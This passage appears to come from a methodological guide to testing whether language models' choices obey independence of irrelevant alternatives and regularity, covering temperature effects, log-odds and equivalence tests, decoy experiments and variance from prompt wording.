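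Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users can't switch off that model's reasoning, so they can't test its choices without it. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's developer forum, users compiled a table showing that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. However, GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

A provider may also apply a different temperature from the one requested. DeepSeek disclosed in the notes to its V3-0324 model that API requests for temperature 1.0 run the model at 0.3. A researcher who didn't know this would report a shift of 0.3 nats as 1.0 nats. For one-token answers, the conclusion about whether IIA holds would still be correct, but the size of the shift and any conclusion about regularity might be wrong.

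### Why the rescaling fails for longer answers

When a model writes several tokens before choosing, the temperature applies to each of them. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model starts by reasoning about price 40% of the time and then always picks X. The other 60% of the time, it starts by reasoning about quality and then picks X 30% of the time and Y 70%. X therefore gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of the answers.

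Lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduces X's share to 19%, because the model now reasons about quality 84% of the time and then picks Y 97% of the time. Under the one-token rule, X's share would have risen to 78%. The lower temperature has changed the most common answer, which can't happen when the answer is a single token.

Temperature can also change whether the odds move at all. Suppose that, when the menu has only X and Y, every line of reasoning leads to X 58% of the time. Adding Z, which the model never picks, produces the split between price and quality described above. At temperature 1, the model picks X 58% of the time from both menus and passes the test. At temperature 0.25, it picks X 78% of the time from the smaller menu and 19% from the larger one, a shift of −2.7 nats in the log-odds.

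*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. At each step, the model raises the token probabilities to the power 1/τ and divides by their new total. For a whole answer, this gives

P(answer at temperature τ) = P(answer at temperature 1)^(1/τ) / (N_1 × N_2 × ... )

where N_1, N_2 and so on are the totals at each step. For a one-token answer there is a single total, which is the same for every label and cancels from the odds. In a longer answer, the later totals depend on the words already written, so they differ between answers and don't cancel. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the resulting bias: low temperatures favour an opening with several less likely continuations over one with a few very likely continuations. In the example, "quality" is the first kind of opening and "price" is the second.

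Mattei and Loureiro show that lowering the temperature can even make the complete text more varied, if it steers the model towards an opening after which the next word is close to a coin toss. Their demonstration uses a two-token toy model, and they leave open how much the effect matters in practice. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) offers some evidence from real models. Across several models and datasets, temperature affected the chance of a correct answer differently from question to question, and harder questions were less likely to share an efficient temperature. A single conversion factor for reasoning models is therefore unlikely to exist. The firm should test such a model at the settings it will use and not extrapolate the results to other settings.

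### The portfolio study

In a study published in July 2026, Buchanan and Foster directly tested IIA in twelve non-reasoning language models, seven open-weight and five closed. Some, such as GPT-4o from 2024, are well behind the current frontier. Each model chose an annual investment portfolio by answering with a single letter, at temperature 1 and without truncation.

The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Returns ran from 2% to 18% in steps of one point and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five, which makes 170 possible portfolios. In the template's example, the choice is between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The third portfolio in the IIA test had a lower return and a higher standard deviation than either of the other two. For this pair, it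 could be a 4% return with a standard deviation of 25%.

For the open-weight models, they read the scores directly. For the Claude and GPT models, they asked about each three-way menu 50 times, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite they used token probabilities. They corrected the gaps for position, using mirrored menus for the pairs, and then converted the log-odds shift D for each menu into an index:

IIA index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

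The index is 1 when the odds don't move and approaches 0 as the shift grows in either direction. A shift of 0.5 nats gives an index of 0.76, 1 nat gives 0.54 and 2 nats give 0.24. Because the index ignores the direction of the shift, sampling noise always lowers it, so even a model that satisfied IIA perfectly would score below 1 if its odds came from sampled answers.

No model came close to a perfect average. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The same models ranked portfolios much more consistently. In at least 86% of the triads that allowed a test, a model that preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third also preferred the first to the third.

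### Menu dependence or sharpness?

The index measures shifts in nats, and the same difference in portfolios corresponds to very different numbers of nats in the two models. The scores may therefore be misleading when they suggest that the small, old Llama model is far less affected by an irrelevant option than the newer Gemma.

Buchanan and Foster estimated this separately, from pairs of portfolios in which neither was better on both return and risk. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

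V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. The gap between two scores is then κ times the difference in V. The scale κ is a measure of sharpness: it says how many nats the model adds for each extra point of V, which has the units of percentage points of return. It is 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B.

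For the template's example pair, the fitted equations give Gemma 4 a preference of 7.6 nats for the riskier portfolio, so the model would choose that portfolio more than 99.9% of the time. Llama's preference is 0.12 nats, so it would choose the riskier portfolio 53% of the time. A model that barely distinguishes the two portfolios has little preference that adding a third could disturb.

Solving the index formula for the shift gives |D| = ln(2 / index − 1), which is 2.73 nats for Gemma 4 and 0.16 nats for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing each shift by the model's κ gives 1.8 and 4.1 points of return, which reverses the order of the two models. The table shows the same calculation for all twelve models. The two columns of implied shifts are approximations calculated from the published averages, and Buchanan and Foster do not report them.

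| Model | IIA index | Identical-options index | Implied shift (nats) | Scale κ | Implied shift (points of return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.000 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 0.001 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.797 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.014 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.269 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
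| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.088 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.836 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| *Closed* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.009 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 0.072 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 0.000 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.008 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |

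Among the open-weight models, the IIA index falls as κ rises, with Gemma 2 the only exception. The largest implied shift is 17 times the smallest in nats, but less than four times the smallest in points of return. Much of the apparent difference in menu dependence between these models could therefore be a difference in sharpness.

The five closed models show no such pattern. The sharpest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, has the highest IIA index of the five, and its implied shift is the smallest of the five in nats and the smallest of all twelve models in points of return. Five models are too few to establish the opposite relationship, and Gemini's result came from token probabilities while the others came from samples. But sharpness doesn't determine the index by itself.

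#### How far to trust the reversal

The calculation can understate a model's average shift because the published index is an average over menus and the formula is nonlinear. Suppose a model's odds don't move in one menu and shift by 6 nats in another. The two indices are 1.000 and 0.005, which average 0.50. The formula converts that average to a shift of 1.1 nats, but the true average shift is 3 nats. The error is largest for models with big, uneven shifts, so the calculation probably understates Gemma 4's shift by more than Llama's.

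It could be large enough to restore the original order. If the sizes of the shifts followed an exponential distribution, in which larger shifts are progressively rarer, the same two index values would imply average shifts of about 10 nats for Gemma 4 and 0.16 for Llama, or 6.8 and 4.2 points of return. The reversal therefore depends on each model's shifts being fairly similar across menus. Averaging |D| before converting to an index would settle which order is correct.

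The choice of pairs and the wording make less difference. When the researchers estimated κ from randomly selected pairs, Gemma 4's scale rose to 2.03 and Llama's barely changed, which widens the gap. When they repeated the tests with two other wordings, the same calculation gave implied shifts of 1.6 and 1.3 points of return for Gemma 4, and 9.9 and 10.9 for Llama.

#### Evidence from retraining

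Buchanan and Foster also retrained Llama 3.1 8B three times with the same target for risk aversion but different targets for κ, which comes closer to isolating the effect of sharpness. The training penalised the model when a dominated option changed the odds. With κ at 1, 2 and 4, the IIA index was 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

If the shift in points of return had stayed the same, quadrupling κ would have lowered the index from 0.948 to about 0.80. The index actually fell much further, and the implied shift rose from 0.10 to 0.28 points. Sharpness explains part of the drop, but the added option also affected the sharpest version more, relative to its own preferences. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger κ makes the model more sensitive to each option's content, so it re-evaluates the original pair when a third option appears.

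A different comparison shows that the index does detect menu dependence. An earlier version of the retrained model had the same risk target but was trained without the penalty. It had a κ of 0.73 and scored 0.355, while the version trained with the penalty had a κ of 1 and scored 0.948. The less sharp model did far worse, with an implied shift of 2.1 points of return, compared with 0.10 for the other.

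#### The link with position effects

Buchanan and Foster note that models that treat identical options unequally tend to have low IIA scores, and they suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds more likely to change when a menu grows. Sharpness could also explain part of this link. The identical-options index uses the same formula as the IIA index, but replaces D with the gap between two labels for the same portfolio. If a sharper model multiplies both the label's advantage and the effect of a third option, it will score lower on both indices even if neither effect causes the other.

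Neither explanation fits the individual results neatly. Gemma 2 treats identical options fairly evenly, with a score of 0.797, but has one of the lowest IIA scores. The closed models all score below 0.08 on identical options, but their IIA scores range from 0.30 to 0.80.

### Comparing models on a common scale

How to compare two models depends on what the comparison is for. If the firm wants to know how many decisions an extra bid would change, it needs the choice probabilities at its own settings. In the example pair, a shift of 2.73 nats against the riskier portfolio would lower Gemma 4's probability of choosing it from 99.95% to 99.2%, while a shift of 0.16 nats would lower Llama's from 53% to 49%. Gemma 4 would therefore change fewer of its answers on this menu despite its far lower IIA index, though it would change more than Llama if both models were near indifference.

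To find which model's valuations depend more on the menu, an evaluator should divide the shift by the effect of a real change in one of the options. Suppose that raising X's delivery-speed score by one point moves the log-odds by 0.05 nats, and adding Z moves them by 0.3 nats. Adding Z then has as large an effect as six points of delivery speed. For one-token answers, this ratio is the same at every temperature because τ divides both effects, so it would be correct even if the provider had run the model at a temperature of 0.3 without saying so.

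The ratio assumes that a point of delivery speed is worth the same number of nats in both menus. Repeating the one-point change in the larger menu checks this. If the effect there is 0.04 nats, the larger menu has compressed the model's preferences by a fifth, and this may account for some of the shift.

Reasoning also complicates the comparison. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the models to explain their thinking first, κ rose from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and roughly doubled for Ministral 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, but barely changed for Gemma 2. They didn't report IIA scores for this condition. If a third portfolio's influence were worth the same number of points of return with and without reasoning, it would move Llama's log-odds almost five times as far with reasoning. A larger shift in nats would therefore not by itself show that reasoning had made the model more dependent on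 the menu.

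## Testing the odds and testing regularity

After fixing the menus, reading method and temperature, the researcher can run two tests on the counts or probabilities from each menu. The odds test checks Luce's rule, which fails if the focal pair's odds change in either direction when an option is added. The regularity test checks a weaker rule, which fails only if an original option's share rises.

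### One example through both tests

Johnson's thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example in which both rules fail. It compares answers that two early Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, gave in 2022 with those of people in the World Values Survey. One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life. The models rarely favour the answer "not at all important", but removing it from the list changes the probabilities of the other answers.

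| Answer | Without "not at all important" | With "not at all important" |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 75% | 84% |
| Not very important | 15% | 7% |

Adding the rarely chosen answer raises the odds of "very important" against "not very important" from 5 to 12. This log-odds shift of ln(12/5), or 0.88 nats, violates Luce's rule. "Very important" also gains nine percentage points, which violates regularity.

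Johnson writes that the models broke IIA repeatedly, but these figures illustrate what a model "might" assign and are not measurements. Johnson scored each answer by its likelihood given the question, then rescaled the scores to add up to 100%. If the prompt contained only the question, dropping an answer would change the percentages but not the odds between the remaining answers. A pattern like the one in the table can arise only if the prompt also lists the answers.

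Johnson also averaged the results over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question. Averaging alone can shift the odds, but it cannot create a regularity violation. If the 75% and 84% were measured averages, at least one paraphrase would have to violate regularity.

### Testing the odds

With sampled answers, the odds test needs four counts. Let x_S and y_S be the numbers of answers choosing X and Y from the smaller menu, and let x_L and y_L be the corresponding numbers for the larger menu.

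log-odds shift = ln(x_L / y_L) − ln(x_S / y_S)

standard error = √(1/x_L + 1/y_L + 1/x_S + 1/y_S)

Suppose a researcher collects 200 answers from each survey menu and gets exactly the shares in the table. The counts are 150 and 30 in the smaller menu, and 168 and 14 in the larger one. The standard error of the shift in log odds is 0.34 nats, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.55 nats. The interval excludes zero, so the data show a shift, but its size is very uncertain. The 14 answers of "not very important" in the larger menu account for three fifths of the variance, so collecting more answers helps mainly by raising that count.

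The formula assumes that all answers to a menu come from the same prompt. If the researcher used several prompts, each prompt needs its own shift. Token probabilities from a single prompt have no sampling error, although identical calls may still return different probabilities.

If one count is zero, the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add a half to every count. Suppose X gets 96 answers and Y gets 4 in the smaller menu, while X gets 97, Y gets none and Z gets 3 in the larger one. Adding a half gives a shift in the log-odds of 2.2 nats, with a standard error of 1.5. Adding a tenth gives 3.7 nats, so the estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

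Fisher's exact test uses the counts of X and Y directly, so it doesn't need the smoothing constant. Here it gives a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a difference at least this extreme would occur about 12% of the time if the odds had not changed. The fall from four answers to none is therefore weak evidence of a shift, even if the smoothed estimate looks large.

### Showing that the odds did not move

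Failing to find a significant shift does not show that IIA holds. Suppose a model chooses X and Y 50 times each from the smaller menu, and 55 and 45 times from the larger one. The log odds of X over Y shift by 0.20 nats, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.67. The data are compatible with no shift, but also with one that would raise X's share of the pair from 50% to 66%.

To claim that there was no meaningful shift, the researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest shift that matters, and then runs two tests, one for whether the true shift is above the margin's lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

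If X and Y are equally likely and the true shift in their log-odds is zero, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 nats needs about 1,710 answers per menu to have an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 0.1 nats, it needs about 6,850.

Rajput and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether other questions in the same call affected Jev's choice. They required the 90% interval for the average change in the correct label's probability to lie within two percentage points of zero, and the typical change per message, regardless of direction, to stay below one percentage point. The second condition was needed because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. All nine versions of the experiment met both conditions.

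The label similar to the correct one shifted the odds by only 0.008 nats on average, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.035. The researchers were more careful with this result, describing it as a failure to reject zero and not as equivalence, because they had set no margin for this label in advance.

An equivalence test can also check a predicted value other than zero. When the added option paraphrases the wrong label, Luce's rule predicts no shift in the log-odds between the original two labels. A rival model, elimination by aspects, assumes that a chooser discards options that lack some desired feature. It predicts that the paraphrase will take half of the wrong label's share and none of the correct label's, which would shift the log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Rajput and colleagues measured a shift of 0.365 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.335 to 0.396, and neither prediction passed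 the test.

### Testing regularity

The regularity test compares one option's share of all answers in the two menus. If the shares are p_S and p_L, from n_S and n_L answers, the test statistic is

z = (p_L − p_S) / √(p_L × (1 − p_L) / n_L + p_S × (1 − p_S) / n_S)

The test is one-sided because only a rise in an existing option's share violates regularity. With 200 answers per survey menu, the nine-point rise has a standard error of four points, which gives z = 2.24 and a one-sided p-value of 0.012. The share of "not very important" fell, which is consistent with regularity.

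The odds test leaves out answers of Z, but the regularity test includes them in the total. The regularity test can therefore miss a large shift in the odds when many of the answers are Z. This happened in the paraphrase experiment with Jev. These are the average probabilities over the 547 messages in the main analysis.

| Label | Before adding the paraphrase | After adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 65.6% | 64.0% |
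| Wrong label | 34.4% | 23.6% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | | 12.4% |

Both original labels lost share, so a regularity test on these averages would detect no violation. But the odds of the correct label to the wrong one rose from 1.9 to 2.7. Regularity may still have failed on some individual messages, since averaging can hide such cases.

The regularity test works best when the added option, Z, gets almost no answers. If Z gets none, any change in the odds between X and Y raises the share of one of them, so the two tests detect the same changes. Researchers who want to show a regularity violation therefore usually add a clearly inferior decoy. An attractive added option calls for the odds test.

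### Relative and absolute shares

Both tests compare a menu with a larger one that contains all its options. The two-triplet design instead compares two three-option menus, one with a decoy meant to help X and one with a decoy meant to help Y. In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Dimitris Katsimpokis, Laura Fontanesi and Jörg Rieskamp recommend a separate measure for each rule in this design.

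For the odds, they use the relative share of the target. This is the target's share of the answers that went to X or Y, calculated within each menu and then averaged. Let r_1 be X's share of those answers when the decoy is meant to help X, and r_2 its share when the decoy is meant to help Y. In the second menu the target is Y, with a share of 1 − r_2, so

relative share = ½ × (r_1 + 1 − r_2) = ½ + ½ × (r_1 − r_2)

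The result is 50% when the odds of X to Y are the same in both menus, provided the two menus have equal weight. In the earlier car example, pooling the choices gave a false 53%.

Katsimpokis and colleagues simulated 55 people making up to 60 choices per menu and found that pooling produced false effects and hid some real ones. The bias grew as the numbers of target and competitor choices differed more between the two menus.

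For regularity, they use the absolute share of the target, which is its share of all answers, decoys included, averaged over the two menus. Regularity limits this average even though nobody has observed the pair. Call the decoys D1 and D2. Then regularity requires

P(X in {X, Y, D1}) ≤ P(X in {X, Y})

P(Y in {X, Y, D2}) ≤ P(Y in {X, Y})

The two probabilities on the right add up to at most one, so the two on the left must as well. An average target share above 50% therefore breaks regularity. By the same argument, an average competitor share above 50% would also break regularity, but the effect would be in the opposite direction.

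The measures give different results in the supplier example from the section on menus. The target's relative share was 56%, so the odds had changed. But the target got 55% of all answers in one menu and 45% in the other, so its absolute share averaged 50%, which is compatible with regularity.

Passing this test does not prove that regularity holds. If X and Y each get 45% in both decoy menus, but X would get 30% in a menu with Y alone, then each decoy has raised X's share by 15 points. Only a test of X and Y without a decoy can detect this violation.

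Katsimpokis and colleagues also state that IIA does not logically imply regularity, but their measures fit the earlier proof that Luce's constant odds do imply it. The relative share divides each target's absolute share by the fraction of answers that went to X or Y. That fraction cannot exceed one, so the relative share is never below the absolute share, and whenever the absolute share is above 50%, the relative share is too. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) shows more generally that IIA implies regularity. It places rules that satisfy IIA inside a larger class formed by mixing such rules, and proves that every rule in that class satisfies regularity.

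#### What changed when researchers used the better measures

Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five studies of people that each tested for attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The pooled and equally weighted measures agreed in 11 of the 15 cases. In three others, the pooled measure indicated an effect that the better, equally weighted measure did not support. In the last, the pooled measure missed a compromise effect that the equally weighted measure only just detected (95% interval 50.1% to 57.9%).

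They then applied the absolute measure to the attraction effect in four of the studies, and the effect remained in three. In the fourth, where people judged the areas of rectangles, the interval was 50.6% to 55.6% for the relative share and 48.2% to 52.6% for the absolute share. That study supports a change in the odds but not a regularity violation.

*Where are the context effects?*, a larger analysis of human experiments, found the same difference in 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three effects clearly changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly. Nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one way, so the result may not hold for other arrangements. It suggests that testing only absolute shares in language models could miss most of the context effects that people show.

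### A hiring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran an early experiment on language models using the regularity test. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and choose a candidate for one of six jobs. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

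Each job had two equally important qualifications. For the nursing job, the target had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the competitor had six in clinical decision-making and three in patient care. The decoy had two and five years, respectively, which is worse than the target on both qualifications but better than the competitor on patient care. The researchers measured how the target's share of all answers changed when they added the decoy. A rise in that share violates regularity and therefore IIA.

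The researchers used all six orders of the three candidates. For GPT-3.5, they read the token probabilities. GPT-4 did not return these, so they sampled 100 answers per order at temperature 1, or 600 per menu. The target's share rose for all six jobs with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, it rose significantly for every job except mechanical engineer.

The researchers also added a long warning that explained the decoy effect and how to avoid it. The average effect did not change significantly in either model. This is weak evidence that warnings don't work, because the comparison covered only six jobs and set no equivalence margin. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly increased it for other jobs.

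#### What the pooled test ignores

For GPT-4, the researchers used a chi-square test to compare the 600 answers from one menu with the 600 from the other. The test treats all the answers to a menu as draws with the same probability, but the candidates' order strongly affected GPT-4's choices. For the nurse job, when the decoy came first and the target last, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy.

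A reversal like that in one order can raise the average over six orders by 17 percentage points. If the other five orders did not change and the target's total rose from 300 to 400 out of 600, the chi-square statistic would be 34, well above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. A researcher who treated each order as one observation would instead have five differences of zero and one of 100 points. Their average would be 17 points with a standard error of 17, which is far from significant.

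The chi-square test can support a claim about the average over all six orders of this exact template, but it cannot show that the decoy works in most orders or would work in other wordings. In the nurse example, adding the decoy also moves the target from second place to third, so part of the jump could be a position effect. Reporting the change for each order, as Valkanova and Yordanov do in an appendix, lets readers see how many orders show the effect.

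The unit of analysis should match the claim. Rajput and colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about messages, so they averaged over the repeated calls and orders within each message. They then computed bootstrap confidence intervals by resampling the messages 10,000 times. Extra calls about the same message make the estimate for that message more precise, but they do not increase the number of messages in the sample.

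### Testing several inequalities at once

Regularity applies to every original option in every larger menu, so a full test involves many inequalities, which order-constrained tests check together. Psychologists developed these tests largely for transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that claims that individuals violate transitivity need evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that such evidence was lacking.

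Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied the approach to ten Llama models. Each model chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five, described in six formats. Each model answered each pair 20 times per format, using ten random seeds and both orders.

The researchers tested two versions of transitivity. The weak version requires that if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The mixture version allows the model to draw a different consistent ranking on each occasion. For up to five options, this means that every three options must satisfy

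P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Each test used a Bayes factor to compare how well two statistical models predict the data. One model allowed only probabilities that satisfy the inequalities, and the other allowed any probabilities. A Bayes factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316. All 11 came from language models tuned for chat or instructions, and 7 of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

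#### Applying the method to regularity

Song and colleagues name regularity as a property to test next. Regularity requires that adding a third option to the pair X and Y not increase the share of either.

One way to calculate the Bayes factor is to start with all possible choice probabilities equally likely and find the chance that they satisfy the rule. The researcher then recalculates that chance given the data and divides the second figure by the first. Regularity requires X's share p in the pair to lie between x and 1 − y, where x, y and z are the shares of X, Y and Z in the larger menu. That range has width 1 − x − y = z. If all divisions among the three options are equally likely, z averages one third, so the chance of satisfying regularity before seeing the data is one third.

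Suppose X and Y get 100 answers each in the smaller menu, and X, Y and Z get 120, 70 and 10 in the larger one. Given these data, the probability that regularity holds is about 2.4%. Dividing this by the prior probability of one third gives a Bayes factor of about 0.07, or roughly 14 to 1 against regularity.

Evidence in favour of regularity is harder to obtain. Even if the data made regularity certain, the Bayes factor would be 1 divided by one third, or 3, just short of the 3.16 that Song and colleagues required, so a single comparison of two menus can never provide substantial support by that standard. With two separate focal pairs, the maximum is 9.

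IIA needs a different calculation because it requires two odds to be equal. Exact equality has zero volume in the parameter space, so the division does not work. The researcher has to compare a model with equal odds against one that specifies how large the shifts in odds might plausibly be, and the result depends on the sizes assumed.

The statistical method can also affect the conclusion. In the reanalysis by Katsimpokis and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the equally weighted relative share indicated an effect in 7 of 15 cases, while Bayes factors above 3 supported an effect in only 4 cases.

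In *Identifying context effect sweet spots*, Cavagnaro, Pettit and colleagues (2023) used order constraints to study context effects in individuals. They expressed hypotheses about preference or indifference in 32 choice problems as inequalities whose form makes the Bayes factors quick to calculate. Testing each person separately avoids mistaking a mixed group for one in which everyone shows the effect.

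#### Using exact probabilities or a simulated null

A researcher who can read token probabilities may not need a Bayes factor. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They compared seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of probabilities across the five models. They checked directly whether each set satisfied the inequalities. For the mixture version, they used a computer to search for a way of weighting all 5,040 rankings of the seven violations that would reproduce the probabilities.

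Weak transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets and the mixture version in 13. But after the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture version on average even though none of its individual sets did. Wasson and colleagues explain that the average of sets that all satisfy the mixture version also satisfies it, so averaging can hide violations but not create them. Regularity has the same property, so a researcher should test it within each prompt before averaging.

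Under an exact check, a breach of 0.001 percentage points counts the same as one of 20 points. Reporting the size of the largest breach, or requiring a minimum size, solves this problem.

In their study of preference cycles, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of a stricter form of transitivity. Under this rule, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They then simulated data that satisfied the rule and checked how often chance alone produced a shortfall as large as the observed one. Luce's form implies this rule, so pairwise choices that break it also count against Luce's form. The same method could test regularity by simulating answers from probabilities that satisfy it.

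### Correcting for many tests

A study with several decoys, orders and focal pairs can involve dozens of tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Holm's method limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three are significant. If the researcher divided by three every time, only the first would be. Rajput and colleagues applied Holm's method to ten tests, covering five kinds of added label in two datasets, and all ten remained significant.

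The correction for multiple testing should cover every test that could have led to the claim. In the hiring experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov found no significant effect for the mechanical engineer with the original decoy, but reported a clear one after giving the decoy the same degree as the target. They had mapped the effect over a grid of five degrees and eight levels of experience. With 40 independent tests at the 1% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The maps for different jobs showed similar patterns, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A claim about that decoy would still need to be tested on new answers.

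Bayes factors can still show violations by chance. Song and colleagues calculated 600 and found 11 violations, few enough that some could be chance. Seven of the 11 were in one model, which is stronger evidence than the total, although those seven are not fully independent because the two versions of transitivity were tested on the same answers.

### Scores based on rankings

Some studies ask the model to rank the options and check whether the order changes. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, did this with 1,140 exam questions, each with four possible answers. They removed one answer, asked for a new ranking, and compared it with the original ranking of the other three. Their score is

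similarity = 1 − (minimum number of edits) / (2 × number of options)

Identical rankings score 100%. With three options, swapping two neighbours counts as two edits and lowers the score to 67%. When the researchers removed a wrong answer, GPT-4o averaged about 80%, which could mean a single swap in 60% of the questions, and Llama 3 70B averaged about 66%. When they removed the correct answer, GPT-4o fell to 66% and Llama 3 70B to 50%.

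The scores may be lower because removing the correct answer leaves three wrong ones, which the model may have little reason to rank in any particular order. Removing a wrong answer usually leaves the correct one at the top, which keeps part of the ranking stable. The lower scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the correct answer has more influence on how the model ranks the others.

Zhao and colleagues set the temperature to zero but did not report how much the rankings changed when they repeated the same question. They also tried different labels, such as Roman numerals instead of letters. Changing the labels alone lowered GPT-4o's similarity to 92.5%, so some of the apparent menu effect could have other causes. The two scores are not directly comparable, because one ranking has four options and the other has three.

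Even a perfect ranking score would not establish IIA, because the odds between two options can change without reversing their order. In the survey example, "very important" stays ahead of "not very important" in both menus while its odds more than double. Near a tie, a small change in the odds can reverse the order. Moving from 51% against 49% to 49% against 51% shifts the log-odds by only 0.08 nats.

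*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) gives an example of the first problem, from a model that chooses from a list of options in one pass. The model's choices between two options predicted well which answer it would choose from a longer list. But the probability of the correct answer calculated from those pairwise choices differed from the measured probability by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

Ranking tests are now moving to tasks without a correct answer. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tests four open models that recommend films for IIA, transitivity, and two rules from Amartya Sen about how choices should change when a menu shrinks or grows. For a service that shows only its top recommendations, a change in order may matter more than a change in odds. A ranking test still needs a comparison with repeated rankings of the same menu, since a model whose answers vary by chance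 will sometimes reverse two films even when the menu stays the same.

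## Separating a menu effect from repeat noise and wording

Suppose the firm measures log-odds of 0.40 nats for bid X over bid Y, and 0.10 nats after adding bid Z. Z may have caused the shift of −0.30 nats, but sending the first prompt twice might have produced a gap as large, or the shift might occur only with the template the firm used.

### Four sources of variation

Measured log-odds vary for four reasons, and repeating the same prompt helps with only the first.

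| Source | What differs between two measurements | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Nothing in the text | More repeats |
| Option order | The place and label of each bid | Using every order equally often |
| Wording | The phrasing or layout around the same bids | More wordings |
| Item | The bids themselves | More pairs of bids |

A test can include all six orders of a three-option menu, but it can't include every possible wording or pair of bids, so the researcher has to sample those.

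Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to plan such a study with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variance of a score by its source. For a shift averaged over I items, W wordings and R repeats, with balanced orders, the same approach gives

variance = s_item² / I + s_wording² / W + s_both² / (I × W) + s_repeat² / (I × W × R)

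Each s² is the variance from one source, and s_both² covers wordings that affect some items differently from others. R appears only in the last term, so adding repeats leaves the first three unchanged.

Kishore illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models, using four versions of the instructions. Agreement between repeated calls with the same model and instructions was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single call was only 0.74 when differences between models and instructions counted as error. Five identical calls raised it to 0.78, while one call with each of four wordings raised it to 0.84. These numbers demonstrate the formula and are not estimates for real models.

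In the extreme case, a model's answers depend on the phrasing of the prompt but never on chance. Repeating the same prompt would then give a perfect reliability of 1.000, however much the answers changed when the prompt was rephrased (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026).

A claim about supplier decisions in general also needs several pairs of bids. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, where rerunning a model on a fixed set of questions can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

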